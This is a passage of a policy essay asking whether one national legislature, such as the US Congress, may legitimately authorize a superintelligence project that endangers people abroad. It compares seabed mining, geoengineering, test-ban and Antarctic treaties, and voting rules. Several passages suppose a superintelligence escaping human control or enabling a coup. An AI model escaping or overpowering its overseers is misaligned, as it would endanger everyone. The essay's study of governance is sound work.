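If NOAA grants the permit, The Metals Company will be safe from prosecution under the Act, and American courts will recognize its ownership of the nodules. Japan would have no reason to recognize that ownership, and as a party to the convention it has a duty not to. That could matter commercially, because the company has tested smelting nodules in Japan and depends on a mining ship from Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, which is also a party.

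In *Combating unregulated mining*, Wang (2026) proposes making this pressure systematic by copying the measures governments use against illegal fishing. Ports could turn mining ships away, and importing countries could refuse the metal. The convention would still not bind the United States, but U.S. permits would be worth much less.

A vote in Congress to allow a superintelligence project would have the same limited legal effect. It would protect the developer from American prosecutors, but it would give Nigeria no reason to accept that the developer may endanger Nigerians. Refusing to recognize a seabed mining licence can discourage mining, because nodules that nobody will buy are hardly worth raising. Refusing to recognize permission for a superintelligence would protect Nigeria much less, because a system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous in countries that had rejected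 its licence. Other countries would have to act before the project finished, perhaps by withholding supplies. A few could do this, since the most advanced AI chips come largely from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines.

Seabed mining and a superintelligence project also wrong people in different ways, if they wrong them at all. Mining uses up a resource that may belong to everyone. If a company took nodules worth $8.23 billion, an equal share for each person alive would be one dollar, which a royalty could repay. The damage to the ocean would be harder to repair, but the shopkeeper in Lagos would probably never notice it. A superintelligence project could kill her in her own shop. She could object to that without showing that she owns part of the seabed or that a 1970 resolution became customary law. The United States couldn't reply, as it does to critics of mining, that it is only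 using something that belongs to nobody.

In another respect, the United States would have a stronger legal position on AI than on seabed mining, because it has full jurisdiction over a data centre in Nevada but no territorial rights in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. International law therefore treats licensing AI as a more ordinary exercise of a state's powers, even though AI is more dangerous.

A freedom of the high seas belongs to every country, so the United States cannot claim it for American miners and deny it to Chinese ones. If ten countries license mining, the nodules run out sooner, but the countries can at least keep their companies off one another's sites by recognizing each other's licences. If ten countries each license a superintelligence project with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one project does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and recognizing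 each other's licences would not reduce it.

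## What can be said for one legislature deciding alone?

Supporters of letting one legislature decide alone have six main arguments. Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a good test of these arguments because scholars have debated for more than a decade who could rightly authorize it. The method they discuss most is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) puts the direct cost of this method at $5 billion to $50 billion a year, which Congress could fund from the defence budget.

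Spraying could start to lower global temperatures within months, according to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), but climate models differ on which regions would get more rain and which would get less. An American vote to start spraying might therefore cool Nigeria but also ruin some of its harvests. A later vote to stop suddenly would make temperatures rebound sharply (University of Amsterdam, *Precaution means non-use*, 2026).

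In *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix* (2013), Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues argued that the technology would favour autocratic control, because a planet-wide system leaves little room for dissent. They added that nobody could prove whether spraying had caused a particular drought, that people might agree to it for one purpose and see it used for another, and that commercial interests would shape it. Horton and colleagues replied that no technology is tied to one form of politics, and that democracies already cope with high stakes and uncertain science. They claimed only that geoengineering could be democratic, not that it probably would be.

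The technology has since moved closer to use. In 2025 the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. The same year, Florida made it a crime to release chemicals into the air to change the climate. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a climate intervention summit in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The British research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling research, but there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the results, according to its *Who decides?* (2026).

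### The most accountable body available

One argument for letting Congress decide alone is that a people has a right to govern itself through representatives it can remove, as Americans can remove members of Congress. An international authority would be further from voters, because governments would appoint its members, and some of those governments have never faced a competitive election. Moving the decision there would take power from Americans without giving much of it to ordinary Nigerians.

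Horton and colleagues add that global democracy is "not on the horizon", so it makes little sense to condemn a decision for falling short of it. They would compare two imperfect worlds, one with the technology and one without. International bodies are imperfect too, since many give Tuvalu the same formal standing as India, and rich countries have more influence in practice.

The premise about accountability is the weak point, because a body is always accountable to particular people. Congress answers to voters in Ohio but not to a shopkeeper in Lagos. For the 96% of humanity outside the United States, even a remote international body in which their government has one seat would be more accountable than Congress. Nigerians, like Americans, have a right to govern themselves. Australia claimed a right of this kind in 1973, when it said that it alone could decide whether to expose its people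 to radiation from French nuclear tests.

A project could require both foreign agreement and a vote in Congress, so Americans could still refuse it. They would lose the power to go ahead alone, which is a real loss, but using that power would also affect people in other countries.

Self-determination is also a poor justification for decisions that voters cannot reverse. Szerszynski and colleagues worried that a programme's purpose would drift, for example from trimming the peak of global warming to cancelling all of it. Horton and colleagues answered that democracies change their aims all the time, and cited the international whaling regime, which began by managing the hunt and ended up trying to stop it. That answer is fair when the next parliament can easily change course. It is weaker for geoengineering, because temperatures would rebound if the programme stopped, and useless if a superintelligence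 has escaped human control.

Congress might lose its authority even if a superintelligence obeyed its operators. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home and make a coup much easier. If they are right, Congress could properly authorize building such a system and then be unable to supervise it.

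### Emissions without foreign votes

Governments let their citizens burn coal and oil, knowing that the warming will kill people abroad through heat, floods and failed harvests. They also loosen the rules on banks whose collapse can cause a worldwide recession, as happened in 2008. Hardly anyone thinks Nigeria should vote on American power stations. If these decisions are legitimate, demanding foreign approval for AI looks arbitrary.

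Horton and colleagues make a similar argument about geoengineering. Spraying would leave some regions better off and others worse off, but so does any temperature target. Governments were also choosing among climates that suit different countries when they agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees.

Anyone who objects to one legislature authorizing a superintelligence project needs to explain how this differs from national decisions on emissions, or else argue that those decisions are not legitimate either. The second argument has some support, since the International Court of Justice held in 2025 that states have duties to protect the climate, and a common practice can still be wrong. But it condemns nearly every government since the industrial revolution.

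Suppose one country's emissions this century will kill 82 million people around the world, a figure invented to match the expected deaths from a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. I suspect most people would still find the project harder to accept, so expected deaths can't be the whole explanation.

Carbon emissions, like a technology that could cause human extinction, can do irreversible harm. Much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries, and melted ice sheets will not return in any period that matters to voters. But the harm from emissions arrives gradually and leaves people alive to respond. A country that loses its harvests can adapt, sue, impose tariffs or bargain for compensation, and later legislatures in the emitting country can change their policy. After extinction, no one would be left to object or to change the policy.

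Another difference is that ending all emissions tomorrow would itself kill people, because farms, hospitals and heating run on fossil fuels. Nobody yet depends on a superintelligence to stay alive, so refusing to permit one would deny people only the benefits they hope it will bring.

These differences justify a stricter rule for a risk of extinction than for emissions or bank regulation. Geoengineering falls in between, since people harmed by it could still protest, though they might have to live with the spraying for decades to avoid the rebound. Climate policy is also a weak argument for letting countries decide alone. Each legislature has had good reason to count the benefits of its own country's emissions and ignore most of the damage, and the draft decision at the November 2026 UN climate conference acknowledged that warming will probably exceed 1.5 degrees within a few years.

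### If others will build it anyway

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI's critics were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that regulation would restrict, had recently called for more of it. Roll Call reported that Trump also said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

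Supporters of this position argue that some other country, probably China, will build superintelligence whatever Congress does, so American abstention would not protect people in Lagos or anywhere else. They also argue that an American project would be at least as safe as a Chinese one, and that an American victory would be better for the world.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational. American leaders think their own superintelligence project has a 10% chance of escaping control. If they hold back, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence, which will either escape control or leave China dominant. They regard those two results as equally bad. A 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance, so they go ahead with their project.

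The shopkeeper in Lagos would weigh the same figures differently. If a Chinese project is as likely to escape control as an American one, American restraint cuts the chance of that happening from 10% to 2% (20% of 10%). She may dislike Chinese dominance, but she probably doesn't think it as bad as being killed. In this example, Washington still has a reason to race even though restraint would remove four-fifths of her risk.

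American restraint would protect nobody only if China were certain to build the system and its project were at least as dangerous as the American one. Suppose China is certain to try and its project has a 20% chance of escaping control. An American project with a 10% chance would halve the danger, but only if winning the race stopped the Chinese project. If both went ahead and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one escaped would be 28%.

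In their main reply, Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that was falling behind would have good reason to steal the system or attack the data centres before the project finished. Good security would prevent theft but make an attack more tempting. Racing would also leave less time for safety work, and the winner would have a machine that could overpower its makers. Two governments that understood this would both prefer that nobody raced.

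Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The table adapts an illustration from the paper, with higher numbers for results a government prefers.

| One country's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Racing is the better choice only if the other country is likely to race. If *q* is the chance that it will hold back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

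But the result depends on valuing a solo win in the race at 2. If it were worth 12, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" implies that the number is very high. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to think it is low, but those reasons will not persuade a president who believes his engineers can control the system. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many scattered sites or with much less computing power.

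Trump's confidence in the American lead weakens his case. A country that is far ahead can pause to improve safety or negotiate without being overtaken. The rivalry argument is strongest when the race is close, which is also when developers who slow down to be careful are most likely to be overtaken.

Research on geoengineering gives some support to both sides. In two ARIA-funded studies, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than climate concerns did, and participants often overlooked the scientists. But the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the world's temperature. A government that wants to go first also has a reason to overestimate the chance that someone else will do it anyway.

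### One government's veto

A rule that every country must consent invites abuse. One government might refuse out of spite, another might demand a huge payment, and a dictator could block a cure that his own people wanted. Unanimous consent would be unlikely even if every government acted in good faith. If each of the other 192 members of the United Nations independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 15%.

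Horton and colleagues make the same objection to people who say that democracy must let dissenters opt out of geoengineering. If dissenters could opt out, the owners of a polluting factory could opt out of pollution rules, and anyone could veto nearly anything. They quote the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that only the original agreement to form a state had to be unanimous. After that, he thought, anyone who chose to live in the country had consented to its laws, including the ones they voted against.

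This is a good argument against requiring unanimity, but it doesn't support letting Congress decide alone. The shopkeeper does not live in the United States and never joined its social contract, so Rousseau's reasoning gives Congress no authority over her. Horton and colleagues extend their argument to global institutions, but those would include her country. They also accept that one state deploying geoengineering against the wishes of the rest would threaten democracy. A country that goes ahead alone resembles the factory owner in their example who wants an exemption from the rules everyone else follows.

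Vetoes can still do great damage, even when the reason for them is hardly selfish. The November 2026 UN climate conference in Antalya ended without adopting its main decision because the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The Marshall Islands consists of low atolls that rising seas may make uninhabitable, and its government thought the text too weak.

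How much harm a veto does depends on what happens if talks fail. If an activity is forbidden until every country agrees to allow it, one hold-out can keep it forbidden, but if it is allowed until every country agrees to restrict it, one hold-out can leave each country free to act. Geoengineering is closer to the second case. Governments have proposed two resolutions on it at the UN Environment Assembly, and neither passed. Superintelligence is in the same position, so at present a single hold-out is more likely to block a ban than a project.

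### Gains for people nobody asked

A superintelligence that worked could help people everywhere. If a decision leaves someone better off on balance, she seems to have no complaint, and a legislature does not need permission from people who have no complaint.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) provides the most favourable figures for this argument. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

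The technology raises someone's life expectancy if the risk is below 1 − a/b, where a is the years she has left without it and b is the years she would have if it worked. The first two rows of the table are Bostrom's cases, and the others apply his method to people who get less of the medicine.

| Person | Years left without it | Years left if it works | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
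| Receives full rejuvenation | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Receives a modest gain | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Receives very little | 40 | 41 | 2% |
| Receives nothing | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Whether foreigners gain depends on how the developer's country shares the results, a question Bostrom's paper leaves out. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though it leaves their expected remaining years unchanged. When he accounts for this by giving extra years less value in an already long life, his model favors more caution.

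Even if the gain is real and everyone gets a full share, it may not replace consent. Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that having enjoyed listening from your window obliges you to give up a day when your turn comes. Receiving a benefit you never asked for does not mean you agreed to give something up for it, and with superintelligence you might lose your life.

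Doctors can justify treating an unconscious patient without consent because she cannot answer, waiting could kill her, and nearly everyone would want the treatment. Only the second condition is arguably true of superintelligence. Foreign governments can answer, developers have years to ask them, and opinions differ widely. The expected benefits are a good reason to ask a country such as Nigeria for its consent, and for it to agree.

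Offering foreigners a part in the research would not be enough either. *Precaution means non-use* argues that taking part in the governance of geoengineering research cannot substitute for the power to decide. A Nigerian scientist on an advisory panel might improve an American experiment, but Nigeria would still have no say over whether the spraying began.

### Does a ban need consent too?

Bostrom's figures also support the argument that if Congress needs the consent of people in other countries to expose them to the technology, it may also need their consent to deny it to them. Bostrom compares the choice to a patient's decision about dangerous surgery when doing nothing would also be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

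A ban also affects people abroad, so if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, as the all-affected principle holds, they seem to be owed a say in the ban too. A patient in Lagos who dies for lack of a cure has lost as much as a neighbour who dies in a failed launch. Under a strict version of the principle that required everyone's agreement, Congress would be wrong whether it permitted the technology or banned it, since neither choice could win that agreement.

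The wrong of imposing risk can count against authorizing a technology without also counting against banning it, but only if withholding a benefit differs morally from creating a danger. Sometimes the difference is obvious. A biologist who could have cured malaria but becomes a baker wrongs nobody, while one who releases a pathogen wrongs others. A ban is harder to excuse in this way because it stops other people from helping, just as someone who ties up a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns does more than fail to attempt a rescue.

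Suppose the lifeguard can reach the swimmer only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers, with a 1% chance of killing them all. Stopping him seems permissible, since the swimmer's need does not give the lifeguard a right to risk the bathers' lives. A ban on superintelligence is more like this case than the first.

Bostrom could answer that everyone who bears the risk also stands to benefit, because everyone will die without treatment. That is true, but people's interests still differ, as he acknowledges. By his method, if a superintelligence would add 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. In his surgery analogy, the surgeon would have to operate on both people at once, including the one who refuses.

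Withholding a benefit can be a serious wrong when the country withholding it helped cause the harm. The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country. If geoengineering would save Nigerians from heat that American emissions helped cause, refusing to use it would look like a driver refusing to call an ambulance for someone he had hit. Researchers who oppose geoengineering would say that it masks the harm without fixing the cause, and that what the United States really owes is to cut emissions. But Congress did not cause old age, so foreigners have a weaker claim to a superintelligence that might cure it than to help with the climate.

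The symmetry argument is stronger against a ban that reaches beyond a country's borders. Sobel's bill would restrict only people in Britain and leave Nigeria free to build what it liked. If powerful states used export controls or force to stop Nigeria, they would be restricting Nigerians directly and would owe them much more than a hearing. The danger to everyone else might justify this, but Nigeria could fairly ask who had judged the danger. Bostrom also warns that a tightly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent or give its enforcers totalitarian power.

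A temporary ban is easier to defend, even by Bostrom's method. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a fifth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by four percentage points, while the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying that year, so it is worth waiting. Each further year reduces the risk by less. The best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after a little over three years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 10%.

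Many people will see that last figure as a reason to reject the method. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic pointed out that people also want the world not to end, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. Bostrom deliberately sets aside future generations and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

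His rough practical advice is to quickly reach the ability to build superintelligence and then pause before full use, because researchers will learn most from studying the real system. Opponents of geoengineering argue that no small test could reveal what spraying would do to the climate, and that a test large enough to reveal it would already impose the risk. The same problem might apply to a finished superintelligence in a laboratory. If it could escape during the tests, the people of Lagos would be in danger before the pause began.

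Congress therefore owes people abroad different things in the two cases. It does not need Nigeria's permission to stop an American company from endangering Nigerians, but before it keeps a ban in place, it should count the patients who may die waiting and listen to their governments. It should also reconsider the ban as the evidence changes.

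## Would approval by several legislatures be enough?

Congress represents about 4.2% of the people a dangerous American project would put at risk, but other countries' legislatures could vote too. Governments usually make joint decisions like this by treaty. A treaty on superintelligence might ban it in all member countries and let them lift the ban only together, perhaps for one project at a time.

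### How a treaty becomes binding

Ratification is a state's final act of binding itself to a treaty. It comes late in the process:

1. Diplomats negotiate a text. Legislators rarely take part.
2. The negotiating governments adopt the text, by consensus or by a vote, which fixes its wording.
3. Governments sign. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signing does not yet bind them, but they must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, according to the international nuclear agency in the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.
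4. Each government gets whatever approval its own constitution requires.
5. The government ratifies, usually by depositing a formal document with the UN or another official keeper of the treaty.
6. The treaty enters into force when enough states, or the right ones, have ratified.

Legislatures vote on a treaty while their governments are seeking approval at home, and some don't vote at all. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree to the treaty, and the House of Representatives has no say. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can vote to block it, but no vote is required. In Australia, the government ratifies treaties on its own authority, though parliament must pass any new laws they require.

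A treaty that 40 countries have ratified may have won a vote in far fewer than 40 legislatures. China's legislature does approve important treaties, but it almost never rejects what the government proposes, so its vote adds little to the government's signature. Even a strong legislature usually gets the text after other countries have agreed on it, when changing a clause would mean reopening the negotiations.

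### People outside the club

Under article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not party to it unless that state consents.

Suppose the legislatures of the United States, China and the United Kingdom all ratify a treaty that licenses one joint superintelligence project. The three countries can give up their own legal claims against one another if the project goes wrong, but they can't give up Nigeria's. They also still owe Nigeria any duties they already had under customary law, such as assessing the danger and giving notice.

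Together the three countries have about 22% of the world's population. If the project carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 64 million of the 82 million expected deaths would be in countries that never agreed to it, which is not much better than the 79 million if the United States decides alone. The three countries would also be the ones that expected to own the technology. They may catch mistakes by checking one another's work, but none of them has much reason to ask whether people in Nigeria, for example, get a fair share of the medicine it produces.

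A small group of countries has a much better claim to stop a dangerous technology than to authorize one. The three governments that signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't need India's permission to stop exposing it to fallout. The British MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister in September 2026 asked him to build "a coalition of the willing" against superintelligence, according to Stan. Such a coalition could legitimately ban superintelligence among its own members. But if it later lifted the ban, it would expose everyone outside the coalition to the risk without their governments having had a vote.

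Including more countries answers this objection, but each added country whose approval is required can block the agreement. How serious this problem is depends on the rule for entry into force, which varies widely between treaties.

### A test ban that needs 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has one of the strictest rules for taking effect. It takes effect 180 days after every country listed in its second annex has ratified it, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). The 44 listed countries were chosen because they had nuclear research or power reactors during the negotiations, as Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains. Negotiators worked by consensus and failed to agree, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly,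 which adopted it by a vote in September 1996.

President Bill Clinton signed the treaty on the first day, but in October 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, so it did not win even a simple majority. Because treaties need a two-thirds vote, 34 senators can block one. Those senators could in principle all come from the 17 least populous states, which together have about 25 million people, or 0.3% of humanity.

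Russia ratified in 2000. In October 2023 its parliament voted to revoke the ratification, and President Putin signed the law that November. Russia cited the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Because countries can revoke their ratifications, the treaty needs 44 approvals that all hold at the same time, and after 27 years it had lost one of them.

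By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the organization that prepares for its entry into force, CTBTO (2026). The countries on the list that have not ratified are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. These nine have about 3.9 billion people, or 47% of humanity, so support is close to universal only when counted by country. They include six of the eight countries known to have tested a nuclear weapon. The other two, Britain and France, have ratified.

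The strict rule made sense because a test ban would achieve little without the countries able to test. But it also gave each of the 44 a veto, including India, which objected to being on the list. The treaty has had effects even though it isn't in force. The CTBTO counts tests on 10 occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 explosions in the previous five decades, and over 90% of the planned 337 monitoring facilities are running. However, the organization can't inspect a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

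### The Antarctic mining convention

A failed treaty can also leave an activity forbidden, or at least suspended. In the 1980s the countries that govern Antarctica spent six years negotiating terms for mining there, and agreed informally to hold off in the meantime. The convention they adopted in Wellington in June 1988 would have allowed mining under strict conditions, and only in areas that a commission of member states had opened by consensus.

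For the convention to enter into force, 16 of the 20 countries with a vote in Antarctic affairs had to ratify it, including every country with a territorial claim on the continent. Australia and France both had claims, and in 1989 they announced that they would not join, so it could not enter into force. A few months earlier, a ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic coast and the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled oil in Alaska. Two years after the announcements, the same group of countries signed a protocol that bans mining in Antarctica, and it has been in force since 1998.

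This is the closest precedent for a joint permission to do something dangerous, and two refusals were enough to replace it with a prohibition. The Australian cabinet and the French government made those decisions without a vote in either legislature. Some Australian ministers cared about penguins, while others thought the convention gave away too much of Australia's claim to the minerals. The rule gave the decisive votes to countries that claimed land, and would have done so even if they had all wanted to mine it, so the precedent may be less encouraging than it first appears to someone who wants a high bar for superintelligence.

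Countries outside the Antarctic group also objected to the negotiations. Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations arguing that Antarctica belonged to everyone, and the General Assembly called for the minerals talks to stop until all countries could take part. The group continued the talks anyway. If Australia and France had joined, 20 governments would have opened Antarctica to mining despite protests from most of the world.

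### A regional parliament and a trade deal

The European Union and Canada finished negotiating a trade agreement in 2014 and planned to sign it in October 2016. Every EU country had to agree because the agreement covered matters that those countries control themselves. Belgium's constitution requires the consent of its regions, and on 14 October the parliament of one region, Wallonia, voted no. Wallonia had about 3.6 million people, less than 1% of the combined population of the EU and Canada.

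Its politicians were worried about farmers and about special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. They held out for two weeks and won clarifications and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court whether the tribunals were lawful. The two sides signed on 30 October. In 2019 the court ruled that the tribunals were compatible with EU law.

The delay was short, though people who remember the episode as a scandal tend to stress that a small number of voters held up a much larger number. The Walloon parliament had studied the agreement more closely than most national parliaments had, and other Europeans benefited from the answers it got to its questions.

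Most of the agreement then took effect in September 2017, before most national parliaments had voted on ratification, under what is called provisional application. This does little harm with tariffs, which governments can restore if a parliament rejects the agreement. In a treaty that permitted superintelligence, provisional application would let the project start while legislatures were still debating, so the drafters would need to rule it out.

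### One mistake in ten legislatures

Suppose ten countries are able to build a superintelligence, and approval from any one of their legislatures is enough for a project to go ahead. A developer proposes a project that is far too dangerous. Each legislature studies it carefully but has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one approves is about 40%.

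Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Even if everyone in the group is careful and well-meaning, the one who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate, and that estimate is likely to be too optimistic. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has overestimated what the item is worth.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests several remedies. Countries could pool their evidence before any of them acts. A country could also treat the others' refusals as evidence that it has missed something. If nine competent legislatures have reviewed a project and rejected it, the tenth should be less confident in approving it. Or the group could adopt a rule for deciding together and follow it.

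Requiring unanimous approval lets the most pessimistic legislature decide. Suppose a project really is safe enough, and each legislature independently has a 90% chance of recognizing this. If all 44 countries on a list like the test-ban treaty's must approve, the chance of approval is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. The results for ten legislatures are as follows.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Chance of approving the dangerous project | Chance of approving the safe one |
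|---|---|---|
| Any one | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Six | About 3 in a million | 99.8% |
| Eight | About 2 in a billion | 93% |
| All ten | About 1 in 10 trillion | 35% |

On these figures, requiring six or eight approvals is far better than either extreme. Raising the requirement from eight to ten reduces an already tiny risk but blocks most of the safe projects. Anyone who thinks a wrong approval could end humanity might still prefer ten, since the developers of a rejected safe project can apply again the next year.

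The tiny probabilities in the table are not reassuring, though, because real legislatures don't make independent mistakes. They read the same safety reports and hear from the same few experts, many of whom have worked for the same companies. Suppose that 4% of dangerous projects come with a report so convincing that every legislature wrongly approves them, and that other mistakes remain independent, with each legislature's overall chance of error still 5%. The chance of a wrong approval when any one legislature can authorize falls from 40% to about 14%, because the mistakes now tend to happen together. But when six must agree, it rises from 3 in a million to 4%, more than 10,000 times as high, and it stays at 4% even if all ten must agree.

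More approvals therefore protect people only if the legislatures have separate sources of information. If ten parliaments all rely on the developer's tests, their approvals may look like overwhelming evidence but provide only about as much evidence as one. If Nigeria's parliament had its own engineers and its own access to the system, its approval would add more safety than those ten.

Correlation between countries' judgments helps in one respect, because it makes unanimous approval easier to reach. If all 44 countries always judged alike, they would approve a safe project 90% of the time. But governments can also refuse because others have refused, as Russia's revocation showed, so one refusal can lead to more.

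The joint rule also has to work when countries leave. A party to the test-ban treaty could withdraw on six months' notice by citing its supreme interests. If a superintelligence treaty required eight approvals out of ten but had the same exit clause, any member that lost the vote could leave and authorize the project alone six months later, which would bring back the 40%. In the United States, withdrawal might not require a vote, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

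This arithmetic assumes that the legislatures are all trying to answer the same question and sometimes get it wrong. They may instead be answering different questions, such as whether the project would benefit their own voters. In the earlier example, where the medicine went mostly to a billion people in richer countries, ten rich legislatures could each calculate correctly that their own voters would gain. All ten would then approve the project, and 7.23 billion people would be worse off.

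### Counting countries or counting people

If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one vote, a simple majority would be 97. The 97 smallest members together have less than 5% of the world's population, but they could approve a superintelligence project over everyone else's objections, or block one that everyone else wanted.

Weighting votes by population fits a danger that threatens each person equally, but it would let seven legislatures accept the risk for everyone. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have just over half of the world's people. The population counted as approving would also include many people who were against the project. If each legislature reflected its voters perfectly and approved by 51% to 49%, and the approving countries had 51% of the world's people, only about 26% of humanity would have supported it.

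The EU combines the two methods. Most decisions by its member governments need support from at least 55% of the countries, containing at least 65% of the EU's population. Applied to the whole world, this rule would require 107 countries with about 5.4 billion people. Neither the small countries nor seven large ones could decide alone. India and China together have 35% of the world's population, so they could block almost any decision if they both opposed it.

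The test-ban treaty would have failed this test. Its 179 ratifications easily satisfy the first part, but the countries that ratified it have only about half of the world's people. That seems a fairer description of the treaty's standing than either "near-universal" or "blocked by nine governments".

A double majority is probably the most defensible of these rules for lifting a ban. It still leaves a minority of up to 35% exposed to a danger they have refused, and a treaty can't authorize that danger on behalf of states that haven't joined it. So the countries in the minority would need to have agreed beforehand to accept votes they might lose. The United States, with 4.2% of the world's population and perhaps the most advanced project, would have the least to gain from agreeing.

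### Foreign seats in a national parliament

Other proposals would leave the decision to a national legislature but include foreigners in it. In the 1990s the American political scientist Philippe Schmitter suggested that countries exchange a few seats in one another's parliaments, an idea he called reciprocal representation. For example, a Canadian elected by Canadians would sit in the US Congress, and an American would sit in Canada's Parliament.

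The political scientist Joachim Blatter has worked out a version for the eurozone. Lacey's *Transnationally affected interests and multilateral decision-making* describes it as a response to the euro crisis, when Greece had to accept harsh austerity from creditor countries whose voters had never heard the Greek side. In an arrangement between two countries, each parliament would reserve 1% of its seats for members elected by the other country. These members could speak and normally vote on matters that affected their voters, but the national members could refuse them a vote if they gave a good reason.

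Lacey rejects the plan. He thinks so few members would get little attention once the novelty wore off, and that if they ever held the balance of power, voters would regard the result as illegitimate. He also doubts that people could keep track of their representatives in several foreign parliaments, since they hardly follow their own members of the European Parliament. Sofia Näsström, another contributor to the debate, worries that nationalists would call the plan interference.

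The problem of numbers is much worse for superintelligence, because it would put every country at risk. One per cent of the US House of Representatives is about four seats, which 192 countries would have to share. If each country had one seat, foreigners would hold 192 seats to the Americans' 435, or 31% of the enlarged House, and Nigeria would have the same weight as Tuvalu. If seats were proportional to population, foreigners would hold 96% of them, and the House would become a world parliament that also set American tax rates. The exchange would not be very reciprocal either, because Nigeria's parliament seldom makes decisions that could kill Americans.

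A few foreign members could still be useful on a committee examining a superintelligence project if they had access to the secret evidence. They could tell their own governments what the developer's tests had found, which the customary duty to notify would not guarantee.

Transnational voting would skip the representatives and let people vote directly in another country's elections. Blatter's proposal comes from a debate titled "Let me vote in your country, and I'll let you vote in mine". The obstacle is the same, since foreigners outnumber Americans by about 23 to 1 and would outvote them unless foreign votes counted for much less. Voters also don't always welcome foreign involvement. In 2004 the *Guardian* invited its British readers to write to voters in Clark County, Ohio, about the presidential election, and many recipients told them to mind their own business.

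### Assemblies of the world

The existing forum for legislators is the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), where national parliaments have met since 1889. More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries discussed responsible AI in Malaysia in November 2025 and issued the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). In April 2026 an IPU committee followed with a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), recognizing that the risks require "urgent, informed and sustained parliamentary engagement". These texts can help a backbencher in a small country raise the subject at home, but they are not binding.

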